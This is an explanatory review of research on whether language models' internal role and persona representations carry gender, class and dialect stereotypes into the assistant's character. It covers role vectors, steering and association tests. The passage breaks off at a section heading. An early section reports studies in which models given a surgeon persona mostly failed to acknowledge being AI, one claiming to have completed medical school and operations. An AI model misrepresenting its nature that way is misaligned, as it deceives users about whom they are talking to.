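# Do a language model's internal representations of roles carry social stereotypes into its character?

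## How a stereotype could pass from a role to a model's character

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. Nurses, engineers, experts and secretaries appear throughout that writing, and to predict it well the model has to learn how such people tend to talk and what others tend to assume about them. Some of those assumptions are stereotypes. A company then trains the model further to answer users as one particular character, a helpful AI assistant. That character resembles some human roles, such as tutor or consultant, so it may have taken on some of the assumptions in the training text about the people in those roles, such as their gender or social class.

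Suppose a developer tells a chat model to act as a nurse, then as a surgeon, then gives it no role, and each time asks how it acquired its knowledge. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested the surgeon and no-role cases on sixteen open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. The models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of answers when the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed before the conversation) was empty, but in only 24.0% when it described a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. One model, Llama 4 Scout, described having completed medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

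The neurosurgeon role comes with a biography but does not appear to come with a gender, though the evidence is weak. Diep counted gendered words in the neurosurgeon answers and found none in 89.0% of them. Masculine words alone appeared in 3.3% and feminine words alone in 3.7%. However, a "he" or a "wife" could refer to a patient, and Diep offers the counts as exploratory only.

Diep's set had no nurse. The nearest evidence for nurses comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), in which OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote short life stories about workers whose gender the prompt left out. The odds that the model made a nurse a woman were nearly seven times the odds for a doctor. But OLMo 3 was writing about a nurse, whereas the model in Diep's experiment was speaking as a surgeon, and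 neither result establishes how the assistant behaves when it answers as itself.

### What researchers measure inside a model

A role is a social position, such as nurse, expert or assistant. A persona is a character that a model plays, and the default assistant is the persona a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it another role. A model's character is the traits, values and manner it shows consistently across conversations.

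As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for directions in that space along which a property, such as gender or expertise, varies. They usually find one by subtracting one set of activations from another. For *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) wrote sentences in which a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and others in which the user sounds new to the subject. They averaged the model's activations over each set and took the difference.

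A role vector is computed the same way. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) recorded a model's activations as it answered a question under a system prompt assigning it a role, such as lawyer, and subtracted its activations on the same question with no role assigned. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the average activations over all roles.

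Researchers compare two directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed. Vectors for different occupational roles tend to have cosines well above 0 with one another. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built two vectors for each role from separate sets of questions. The average cosine was 0.79 between vectors for the same role and 0.37 between vectors for different roles. Because of this overlap, a positive cosine between the nurse vector and a feminine direction is little evidence of a stereotype unless it is compared with the cosine for another role, such as engineer.

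A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. In activation steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is generating, then checks whether the output changes. The new activation is $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and sometimes character training, which deliberately shapes its traits and values.

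### Stereotypes, warmth and competence

A stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait or role that someone applies to individuals regardless of the facts about them. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) distinguishes this from an impression, which is an inference about one person. An impression becomes a problem when a generalisation about the person's group determines it.

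Gender stereotypes associate nurses with women and engineers with men. Cultural stereotypes attach traits to people by ethnicity, nationality or way of speaking. When Deas and McKeown compared matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, their probes scored writers of African American Language as clearly less competent and, to a smaller extent, less warm. Status stereotypes are based on income, schooling or rank. Fuentes and Mueller had users describe themselves as "high income" or "low income", and the reading level of the answers shifted with the label in every model they tested. Gender and race labels mostly changed the activations without changing the reading level.

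The stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, describes stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly or hostile the intentions of a person or group seem, and competence is how able they seem to act on those intentions. Rating each dimension as high or low gives four combinations, and psychologists have linked each to emotions and behaviour. People tend to pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, envy groups they see as competent but cold, and meet groups they see as low on both with contempt, harassment or neglect.

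The stereotype content model is useful here because it doesn't sort stereotypes into positive and negative. Calling women nurturing, for example, is both a compliment and a stereotype. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) surveyed 97 people and three language models about seven groups. The people and all three models rated women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. The models date from 2024 or before, so newer ones may answer differently. The prompts also asked how society views each group, so the answers measure knowledge of stereotypes at least as much as any tendency to apply them.

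Warmth alone doesn't show that the assistant carries a stereotype, though. A patient, supportive assistant scores high on warmth, as does the stereotypical nurse, but the assistant's makers trained it to be supportive. A researcher also needs evidence that the assistant acquired an association with the stereotyped group along with the trait.

### Describing a role, attributing it and playing it

Studies of roles in language models often differ in whose role they examine. In the OLMo 3 stories, the model describes a nurse. In other work, the model attributes a role or social group to the user. *DAIQ* (2025) audited the demographic traits that models inferred about users from their questions, and found that nursing and caregiving contexts led models to guess that the user was a woman. The probes of Deas and McKeown and the expertise direction of Fuentes and Mueller also concern the user. Diep's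 neurosurgeon and the role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues concern a role that the model itself plays.

A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. For example, a model could make every nurse in its stories a woman but show no sign of gender when it speaks as a nurse itself.

Some evidence suggests that a model uses much of the same machinery to represent roles and its own character. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that probes work much the same way on traits the user or the assistant had stated about themselves as on traits of third parties, and its tests found no special place for information about the self. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) appears to suggest less sharing. It tested which pieces of text each of a range of personas would claim as its own, and found that the Assistant character was structurally distinct in the model's internal representations.

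The two results are probably compatible. A model may store facts stated in a conversation, such as "I'm a nurse", in the same place whoever they are about, and store the character that post-training built up over many examples separately. If that's right, a stereotype about nurses should pass fairly easily from nurses in stories to users who say they are nurses. We would need separate evidence to conclude that it also passes into the assistant's character.

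### Four claims that must hold together

For a stereotype to reach the assistant's character from a role, four things have to be true of the same association in the same model:

1. The role's representation contains the association, such as nurse with women.
2. The model uses the association when it writes or decides something.
3. The default assistant draws on that role.
4. The association survives post-training.

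A feminine lean in the nurse vector would support the claim that the association is present if the lean holds across different wordings, exceeds that of other occupations, and remains after the experimenter removes names and pronouns. Agreement with an association test, which scores how strongly a model links two sets of words, would add support. If the lean vanished along with the pronouns, the probe was probably detecting vocabulary. Deas and McKeown guarded against this by comparing their probes with a classifier that saw only which words occurred, and the probes did better in most of the model's layers. Asking the model directly is no substitute for these tests. When they asked three chat models for an impression of the user, the answers matched the traits behind the message only about half the time, roughly chance, because the models tended to call everyone warm and competent.

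A probe can find an association in a model that the model does not use, a caution that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeat from earlier probing research. The test of use is to change the representation and see whether behaviour changes. Fuentes and Mueller did this with a hiring task. Adding the expertise direction raised the rate at which the model Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 24.8%. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly by the race or gender that candidates' names suggested. Demographic details slightly shift the model's representation along the expertise direction, but apparently not enough to change its hiring recommendations.

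The best evidence that a model does not use an association between a role and a stereotype would be an experiment that removes the association and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A failed attempt at steering is weaker evidence, because steering can have little effect even when the model's role vectors are stable and clearly separate. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted such vectors from both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Injecting them raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen, but by at most 7.0 on Llama.

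The main evidence so far that the assistant draws on human roles comes from Lu and colleagues. In post-trained models, they computed the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many played roles to the default assistant. They then added it to the activations of base models, which had not been trained to be assistants. This made the base models more likely to complete "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. The result fits the persona selection model, the theory that post-training selects one of the characters a base model can already play. Lu and colleagues warn that the resulting persona "could easily reflect unwanted associations".

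That is a warning, not a measurement. The assistant might take on a therapist's patience without the therapist's presumed gender. If changing the gendered part of the therapist representation altered the assistant's manner when it had no role to play, that would support inheritance. It would count against inheritance if the overlap between the therapist and the assistant came only from shared tasks, such as explaining things politely, and the gendered part had no counterpart in the assistant.

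Evidence on whether stereotypes survive post-training comes from Gadhia and colleagues, who compared the OLMo 3 base model with three successive stages of post-training. The odds that a worker whose gender was not specified was written as a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those in the base model. Carpenters and mechanics remained unlikely to be women at every stage, so post-training changed the overall odds much more clearly than it changed the occupational stereotype. If the gap between nurses and carpenters had closed, the result would have counted against survival, but the activations would still need checking because the stereotype could persist there without appearing in the output. These stories are again about people the model describes, so they show that an association outlasted post-training but not that it became part of the assistant's character.

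Post-training can also add associations that the base model never had. An assistant that picks up a stereotype this way didn't inherit it from a role. Telling an added stereotype from an inherited one requires comparing the assistant with its base model, which companies often don't release.

The existing results also come from different models. The link between nurses and women comes from OLMo 3, the intervention on hiring from Gemma, and the finding about supportive professions from other models. Each result makes its own claim more plausible, but establishing the whole chain would require showing all four links in the same model.

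### Why the baseline matters

Whether a result counts as a stereotype depends on the baseline a researcher compares it with. *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (World Health Organization, 2025) reports that women make up 85% of the world's nurses. If a model writes a hundred stories about nurses and makes 85 of the nurses women, it matches the workforce but is 35 percentage points above an equal share. Neither comparison captures the error when a man mentions his night shifts on a ward and the model addresses him as a woman. The model has applied a generalisation about nurses to an individual whose gender it did not know.

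A model would be right about the most individual nurses if it guessed "woman" every time. It would be right in 85% of cases, but it would be wrong about every man in the profession and put the share of women at 100%. Guessing "woman" at random 85% of the time would match the workforce totals, but would be right in only 74.5% of cases ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$).

A model can also decline to guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports on four models that take images as well as text. When asked an open question about pictures of nurses whose faces or figures were obscured, the models declined to name a gender for 92% to 100% of the images. When the prompt forced a choice, they answered "female" for 42% to 67%. Those answers look skewed towards men if the standard is the American nursing workforce, which is 87.3% women, but roughly fair if the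 standard is an even split.

OLMo 3 shows the opposite skew. Gadhia and colleagues found that it depicted workers as women more often than the American workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated occupations. Anyone who looked only at that comparison would report a bias towards women and could miss the distance between nurse and carpenter. The researchers explicitly treat labour statistics as a reference point and not a target, which seems right because the makeup of a workforce depends partly on who felt welcome in the job.

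When a model plays a role, the natural baseline is the model's answer to the same question with no role assigned, as in Diep's comparison. The default assistant has no such baseline, because the answer with no role assigned is already the assistant's. A researcher who suspects that the assistant's manner is gendered or high-status needs another standard of comparison: the base model, the same model in other roles, or people's judgements of comparable text by human writers.

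## Testing which social groups a model associates with a profession

Most association tests descend from the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People use two keys to sort words as quickly as they can. They tend to be faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of the strength of the association. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), psychologists traditionally took this association to reveal an unconscious attitude. A growing number now think it mostly reflects which things a person has often come across together.

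Language models learn from this kind of co-occurrence, so the idea carries over to them fairly naturally. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced the reaction time with the closeness of word vectors. *Science* published a revised version in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) works on a word embedding, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear around it. They used the GloVe embedding, which was computed from 840 billion words of web text and represents each word with 300 numbers.

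### How the Word Embedding Association Test works

The researcher proceeds in five steps:

1. Choose two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as two groups of professions, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as words for women and words for men.
2. For each target word $w$, take its average cosine similarity with the words in $A$ and subtract its average cosine similarity with the words in $B$:
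$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$
3. Add up $s$ over $X$ and subtract the sum over $Y$. The result is the test statistic.
4. Compute the effect size, which is the mean of $s$ over $X$ minus the mean over $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words. It cannot exceed 2.
5. Run a permutation test. Divide the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that match or beat the real one.

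This small example uses invented numbers. $X$ consists of "nurse" and "librarian", $Y$ of "engineer" and "carpenter", $A$ of "she" and "woman", and $B$ of "he" and "man".

| Target word | Mean cosine with "she", "woman" | Mean cosine with "he", "man" | Difference $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| librarian | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| engineer | 0.19 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| carpenter | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

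The statistic is 0.28 − (−0.20) = 0.48. The two means are 0.14 and −0.10, and the standard deviation of the four differences is 0.124, so the effect size is 0.24 / 0.124, or about 1.93. Nurse and carpenter are equally close to the male words, and nurse counts as feminine only because it is even closer to the female words.

An effect size of 1.93 is nearly the maximum, but it isn't statistically significant because there are only six ways to divide four words into a first pair and a second pair, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 divisions, so a real pattern can be statistically significant.

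On the real embedding, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words, and 1.81 for associating male names with career words and female names with family words. People had scored 0.72 on a career and family test that used the same words. The human figure reflects variation among people and the embedding's reflects variation among words, so the larger number doesn't show that the embedding is more sexist than the people.

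They computed a standardised version of $s$ for 50 occupation words and compared it with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women. The correlation was 0.90, which shows that the associations follow workforce statistics. It does not show that they are the right size, because the correlation would be just as high if the embedding exaggerated every gap between occupations by the same factor.

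### Word lists, debiasing and words in context

Also in 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had people rate the analogies an embedding produced for "she" and "he". Nine raters called the pair nurse and surgeon biased, and one called it appropriate. The researchers then removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral. The raters objected less to the corrected embedding's analogies, although eight still called hostess and bartender biased.

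In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that this sort of correction leaves each word's neighbours largely in place. "Nurse" may end up no closer to "she" than to "he" but still be near "receptionist" and "hairdresser", so anyone who knows the gender associations of a few words in the cluster can infer those of the rest. For this reason, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) avoided such methods in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, expecting them to improve the WEAT score without changing behaviour. Similarly, a nurse role vector at right angles to a gender direction may still resemble the vectors of other professions that people associate with women.

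The score also depends on which words the researcher picks. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the existing Spanish translation of the test kept English names such as Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish and sound upper-class. Most of its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so grammar moved both lists closer to the words for women. A researcher can also miss a prejudice by not thinking to test for it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never checks Indian surnames for associations with caste.

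A present-day language model computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, so there is no single vector to test. In 2019 one group of researchers extended the WEAT to whole sentences, and another extended it to models whose vectors change with context. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes the second extension as placing the target and attribute words in sentence templates. The choice of template can therefore also change the result. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared a range of bias measures and attributed their disagreement partly to differences in templates and in how researchers extract the vectors.

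### Professional prestige and national prestige

Embeddings also contain the social standing of professions. Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas (2020), in *The presence of occupational structure in online texts based on word embedding*, computed the cosine between every pair of about 200 occupation words. They then used factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that could account for the pattern of similarities. They gave the method no information about status, but in an embedding of general web text, the first of three factors correlated at 0.71 with a standard index of occupational status, which sociologists compute from education and income. The embedding and the index ranked 75% of occupation pairs in the same order. When the researchers allowed a fourth factor, it was gender, with receptionist, waitress, babysitter, manicurist and hairdresser at the top.

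Among the exceptions, doctors and dentists came out lower than their positions on the index would suggest, perhaps because people of every class visit them and mostly write about them when ill. "Secretary" came top on the third factor, which roughly tracked power within organisations, above mayor and senator. Office secretaries rank near the middle of the index, so "secretary" probably came top because one vector has to cover both office secretaries and secretaries of state. Testing the word "assistant" this way would raise the same problem, because it covers shop assistants, assistant professors and AI systems.

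If a model represented every kind of prestige along one dimension, a prompt that raised a character's professional status might also make the character sound like someone from a rich country. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, tested whether job prestige and country prestige are related in four multilingual models that turn sentences into vectors. He filled sentences such as "Working as [JOB] is considered prestigious" with 60 job titles and found the dimension along which the vectors varied most. That dimension separated high-prestige from low-prestige jobs with 85% to 93% accuracy. He then placed 40 European countries on the same dimension.

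In three of the models, a country's position on the job dimension had almost no correlation with its GDP (0.08 or 0.09). The models did encode national wealth, but separately from job prestige. When the sentences were about countries, the main dimension had correlations of 0.47 to 0.79 with GDP. The exception was Distilled mUSE, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, where the correlation between the job dimension and GDP was 0.41. These are small models by current standards, and the prestige ratings came from an American survey, so the result is best taken as a reason to test a role vector for gender, class and nationality separately, rather than treat finding one as evidence of the others.

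Models can also associate dialects with jobs of different status. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models texts in either African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to words describing the writer. The occupations the models linked most weakly with African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly required a degree. Those they linked most strongly included cook, soldier and guard.

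The results were much more favourable when the prompt did name African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives each model preferred from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for named African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The average for speakers of the dialect barely changed, going from −1.15 to −1.03. The models are old, but the comparison is another reason not to rely on a model's answers to direct questions.

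### Asking a model to pair words

Companies rarely let outsiders read the vectors of their best models, so *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only a prompt. In this Word Association Test, the model gets a shuffled list of words, half from each of two categories, and must write one of two names or group labels after each word. For gender and career, the names might be Julia and Ben, and the words might include "wedding" and "office".

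The stereotype links each label with one of the two categories, such as Julia with family words and Ben with career words. Let $p_1$ be the share of the words labelled "Julia" that are family words, and $p_2$ the share of the words labelled "Ben" that are career words. The score is

$$\text{bias}=p_1+p_2-1.$$

The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 if the pairings are balanced and −1 if every pairing reverses it. In one answer that Bai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences or mathematics. The score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

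They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a significant bias on 19 of the 21. Race produced the strongest effect, followed by gender. Yet GPT-4 had done very well on a benchmark that tests for stereotypes more openly, where it correctly identified 98% of the questions that didn't contain enough information to answer.

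Training is probably part of the reason a model can be cautious when asked to judge people but still give stereotyped answers in a word test. A question about which of two people didn't work hard enough resembles the cases developers use to teach a model caution, while a list of words to label looks harmless. The models Bai and colleagues tested never refused the word test, but they refused about 20% of the decision questions. The format matters too. The model has to attach one of two names to "wedding", nothing else in the prompt favours either name, and the stereotype is the most obvious pattern available. A person who rejected the stereotype could complete the list the same way just by guessing what the experimenter had in mind. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model knows a stereotype and will use it to settle an otherwise arbitrary choice, but much weaker evidence that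 it would apply the stereotype to a real nurse.

Newer models still score high on the test, but some score much lower when they reason before answering. Apsel and Jones tested models from four companies on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Models | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
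| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. For Claude, the researchers only switched a setting. They also tested word pairs with no social content. For example, "cause" is a neutral word that tends to appear near unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce those associations in any model. This suggests that the associations remain available and that, in some models, reasoning brings in what the model has learned about avoiding social stereotypes. Giving a model a personality in its prompt seems to do less. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) found in *The Illusion of Debiasing* that this barely changed scores on the same test.

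### When a profession is only mentioned

In all of these tests, the researcher deliberately pairs a group with a profession. A model can also connect the two when the profession belongs to someone else in the text. Researchers call this semantic leakage, meaning that an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the model's answer. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may complete the sentence about his job with "school bus driver".

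*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that a detail about one person can influence a model's answers about another, which an attempt to build a coherent picture of one person would not explain. The prompts split the information between two people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The study used nine models: the base and chat versions of four small open models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all nine, the answers about Michael were closer in meaning to koalas than chance would predict. In four, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

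A repeat of the experiment used 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, including professions. In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept ("Someone works as a nurse"). In the indirect condition, the concept is merely present ("Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse"). The model then had to give the likely gender of the "someone". When a concept associated with women was merely present, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, the indirect effect was 73% as large as the direct one.

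The bias was present before the models had written anything. In the four base models, Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the first word after the sentence containing the concept would be female or male. Mentioning the concept shifted the odds in the stereotyped direction for 119 of the 124 concepts. Part of the shift towards women was unrelated to stereotypes, because neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the odds slightly that way, but concepts associated with women moved them several times as far. The prompts were all short and in English. Eight of the nine models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

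Suppose an experimenter studying role vectors tells a model to act as a nurse, and its activations move in a feminine direction. The model may be representing its character as a woman, or the word "nurse" in the prompt may be making feminine words more likely for anyone in the conversation. The experimenter could compare this with a control prompt that mentions a nurse in passing but gives the model no role. If the activations moved almost as far, the experimenter would have little evidence about the character.

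### Whether association scores predict behaviour

Researchers call a bias score intrinsic if they compute it from a model's vectors, and extrinsic if they compute it from errors or unequal treatment in an application. For years many of them assumed that lowering intrinsic bias would also lower extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this across hundreds of trained models. They made embeddings more or less biased, measured each with the WEAT, and built applications that used them. One application worked out which person a pronoun referred to, and could wrongly link "she" to the nurse instead of the farmer. Another detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The WEAT score and the application's bias had no correlation or a negative one in most conditions, and a moderately high correlation in a handful.

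Later work found that the link holds in some cases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application's test data. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even with an embedding whose WEAT score was zero, the pronoun system's accuracy score differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers computed the intrinsic and extrinsic scores on different datasets. An association score thus has some predictive value when its words match those in the test data and the task depends on the association, as it does when a system decides whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer.

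The evidence from chat models is similarly split. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the Word Association Test and then, in the same prompt, make a related decision, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models predicted the decisions less well. But GPT-4 made each decision just after writing a list of associations, and the semantic leakage results suggest that the list could have influenced the choice. Running the two tests in separate conversations would remove that problem but make it harder to match individual association scores with decisions. According to Feng and colleagues, Sivakumar and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' intrinsic biases stayed strongly correlated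 with their biases after prompting.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured models' associations separately from their decisions, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. For associations, the study had eight current models divide 100 points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. The models gave elite surnames 6 to 62 more points than common surnames for high-status outcomes, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. For decisions, the models scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with the surname on each profile varied and the evidence kept identical.

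The surname made almost no difference to those scores. In five models the effect was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no clear advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20, but with so few models that figure is very imprecise (a 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.8). The individual models are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had two of the strongest associations, but the surname had almost no effect on their decisions.

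Differences between the tasks help reconcile the two studies. Abdullah X's models had relevant evidence about each applicant and scored one applicant at a time. GPT-4 had to assign Julia to one workshop and Ben to the other, based on little more than their names and the profiles it had just invented. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time instead, GPT-4 discriminated less. Hofmann and colleagues also found unequal treatment when there was almost no evidence. When the only information about a defendant was a short text, models convicted in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standardized American English.

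On this account, a model's association between nurses and women should matter most when the model has to supply missing information, such as when it chooses a pronoun for a nurse whose gender the prompt doesn't give. It should matter much less when the model scores a male nurse's job application that lists his qualifications. No study here has tested this prediction by comparing both cases on the same model with the same association.

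## Extracting a role from a model's activations and reading its social content

An association test measures what a model links with the word "nurse". A role vector should tell us more about the model's character, because it captures how the activations change when the model answers as a nurse. If part of that change lies along a direction that represents femininity, or a particular class or country, the role may contain a stereotype. Checking this requires reliable estimates of both the role vector and the direction it is compared with.

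In November 2026, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues published a thoroughly tested method for extracting role vectors. They extracted vectors for six occupational roles, including a mergers and acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a cashier and a competitive athlete, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### From a set of answers to a role vector

If the lawyer answered only legal questions and the cashier answered only questions about shops, the difference between their activations would mostly reflect the subject matter. So every role answers the same 90 questions. For each role, 15 come from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other five. The researchers then build the vector in four steps, separately at each layer:

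1. Assign the role in a system prompt that describes its habits and way of reasoning. Have the model answer all the questions, and average its activations over each answer.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under its default prompt, and subtract those activations question by question. For role $r$ and question $i$:
$$\tilde h_{r,i}=h_{r,i}-h_{\text{default},i}$$
3. Have a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, score each answer from 0 to 3 for how strongly it expresses the role. Discard answers that score below 2, along with incoherent or repetitive ones. Average the rest, weighted by their scores $s_{r,i}$. For questions inside the role's field:
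$$v_{\text{in},r}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{in}}s_{r,i}\,\tilde h_{r,i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{in}}s_{r,i}}$$
Compute $v_{\text{out},r}$ the same way from the questions outside it.
4. Give the two averages equal weight:
$$v_r=0.5\,v_{\text{in},r}+0.5\,v_{\text{out},r}$$

The subtraction removes most of what the question contributes, since both answers respond to the same question. The equal weights keep the 75 outside questions from outweighing the 15 inside ones. Answers that score 2 stay in because a lawyer advising on a training plan, for example, will show the role only in small habits.

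Qwen's default prompt includes a line stating the model's identity, and the role prompt replaces it. A role vector extracted from Qwen may therefore partly reflect the absence of that line. This would add the same component to every role vector, which could affect a reading of their social content.

### Whether the vectors are stable and distinct

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a role vector from a single run could be due to chance. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each role 30 times. With sampling settings that let the answers vary, the average cosine similarity between two extractions of the same role was 0.90 to 0.98 on Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 on Llama, depending on the role and the settings. Every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's average.

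The hardest roles to tell apart were the mergers lawyer and the professor of corporate law, who know much the same things but approach them differently. Their vectors were 49 to 53 degrees apart on Qwen, depending on the layer, and 37 degrees apart on Llama. The Llama vectors overlap a lot (a cosine of 0.80), but two extractions of the same role were typically closer than that.

A role's vectors also stayed similar across subjects. On Llama, a role's inside and outside vectors had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for different roles, and the gap was wider on Qwen. The exception was Llama's cashier. At one setting, only 10% of the vectors built from the cashier's answers to outside questions matched the cashier best, perhaps because a cashier discussing a subject like corporate law doesn't sound much like a cashier.

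Much of each vector is common to all six roles. The average of the six vectors accounted for 36% to 76% of a vector's squared length on Qwen and 65% to 84% on Llama. When the researchers subtracted this average, the angle between the lawyer and law professor vectors grew to between 75 and 80 degrees on both models. They did not establish what the shared part represents, although it is consistent with a general shift that comes with playing any role.

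### A clean vector may not control behaviour

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations while it wrote its answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and the judge gave it full marks for the role. Qwen's success rate rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, a gain of 22.8 percentage points before rounding. A random vector of the same size made no clear difference. Llama's success rate rose by 7.0 points, but only when the model always chose the most probable next word.

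In single answers, the vector alone never did better than telling the model its role. On Qwen the two were about level overall at the setting where steering worked best, but on questions in the role's own field the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the vector 55.6%. On Llama the vector did about 20 points worse. Adding the vector at low strength to the prompt improved results by 5.0 to 7.8 points wherever the answers stayed coherent enough, but it didn't make the role last longer over a 30-turn conversation.

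Llama's poor result is more instructive because its vectors had passed the same tests as Qwen's. The researchers tried 103 combinations of layer and strength on Llama, and none raised the average role score above the unsteered level. They also built a vector for answering in French. It produced clean, coherent French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers at its best strength and in none of Llama's at any strength, so the problem extended beyond roles. It may be specific to this method, since persona vectors, a related method for character traits, did steer the same Llama model.

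A clean representation does not necessarily control a model's behaviour, so steering Llama with a nurse vector would be a poor test of whether the vector encodes gender.

The size of a component is also a poor guide to its effect. On Qwen, the role-specific part of the vector gave 16.9 of the 22.8 points when the researchers injected it alone. The shared part gave 4.4, even though they injected it at a slightly larger size. A gendered component could make up a small share of the nurse vector and still affect the model's behavior.

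### Building a gender direction

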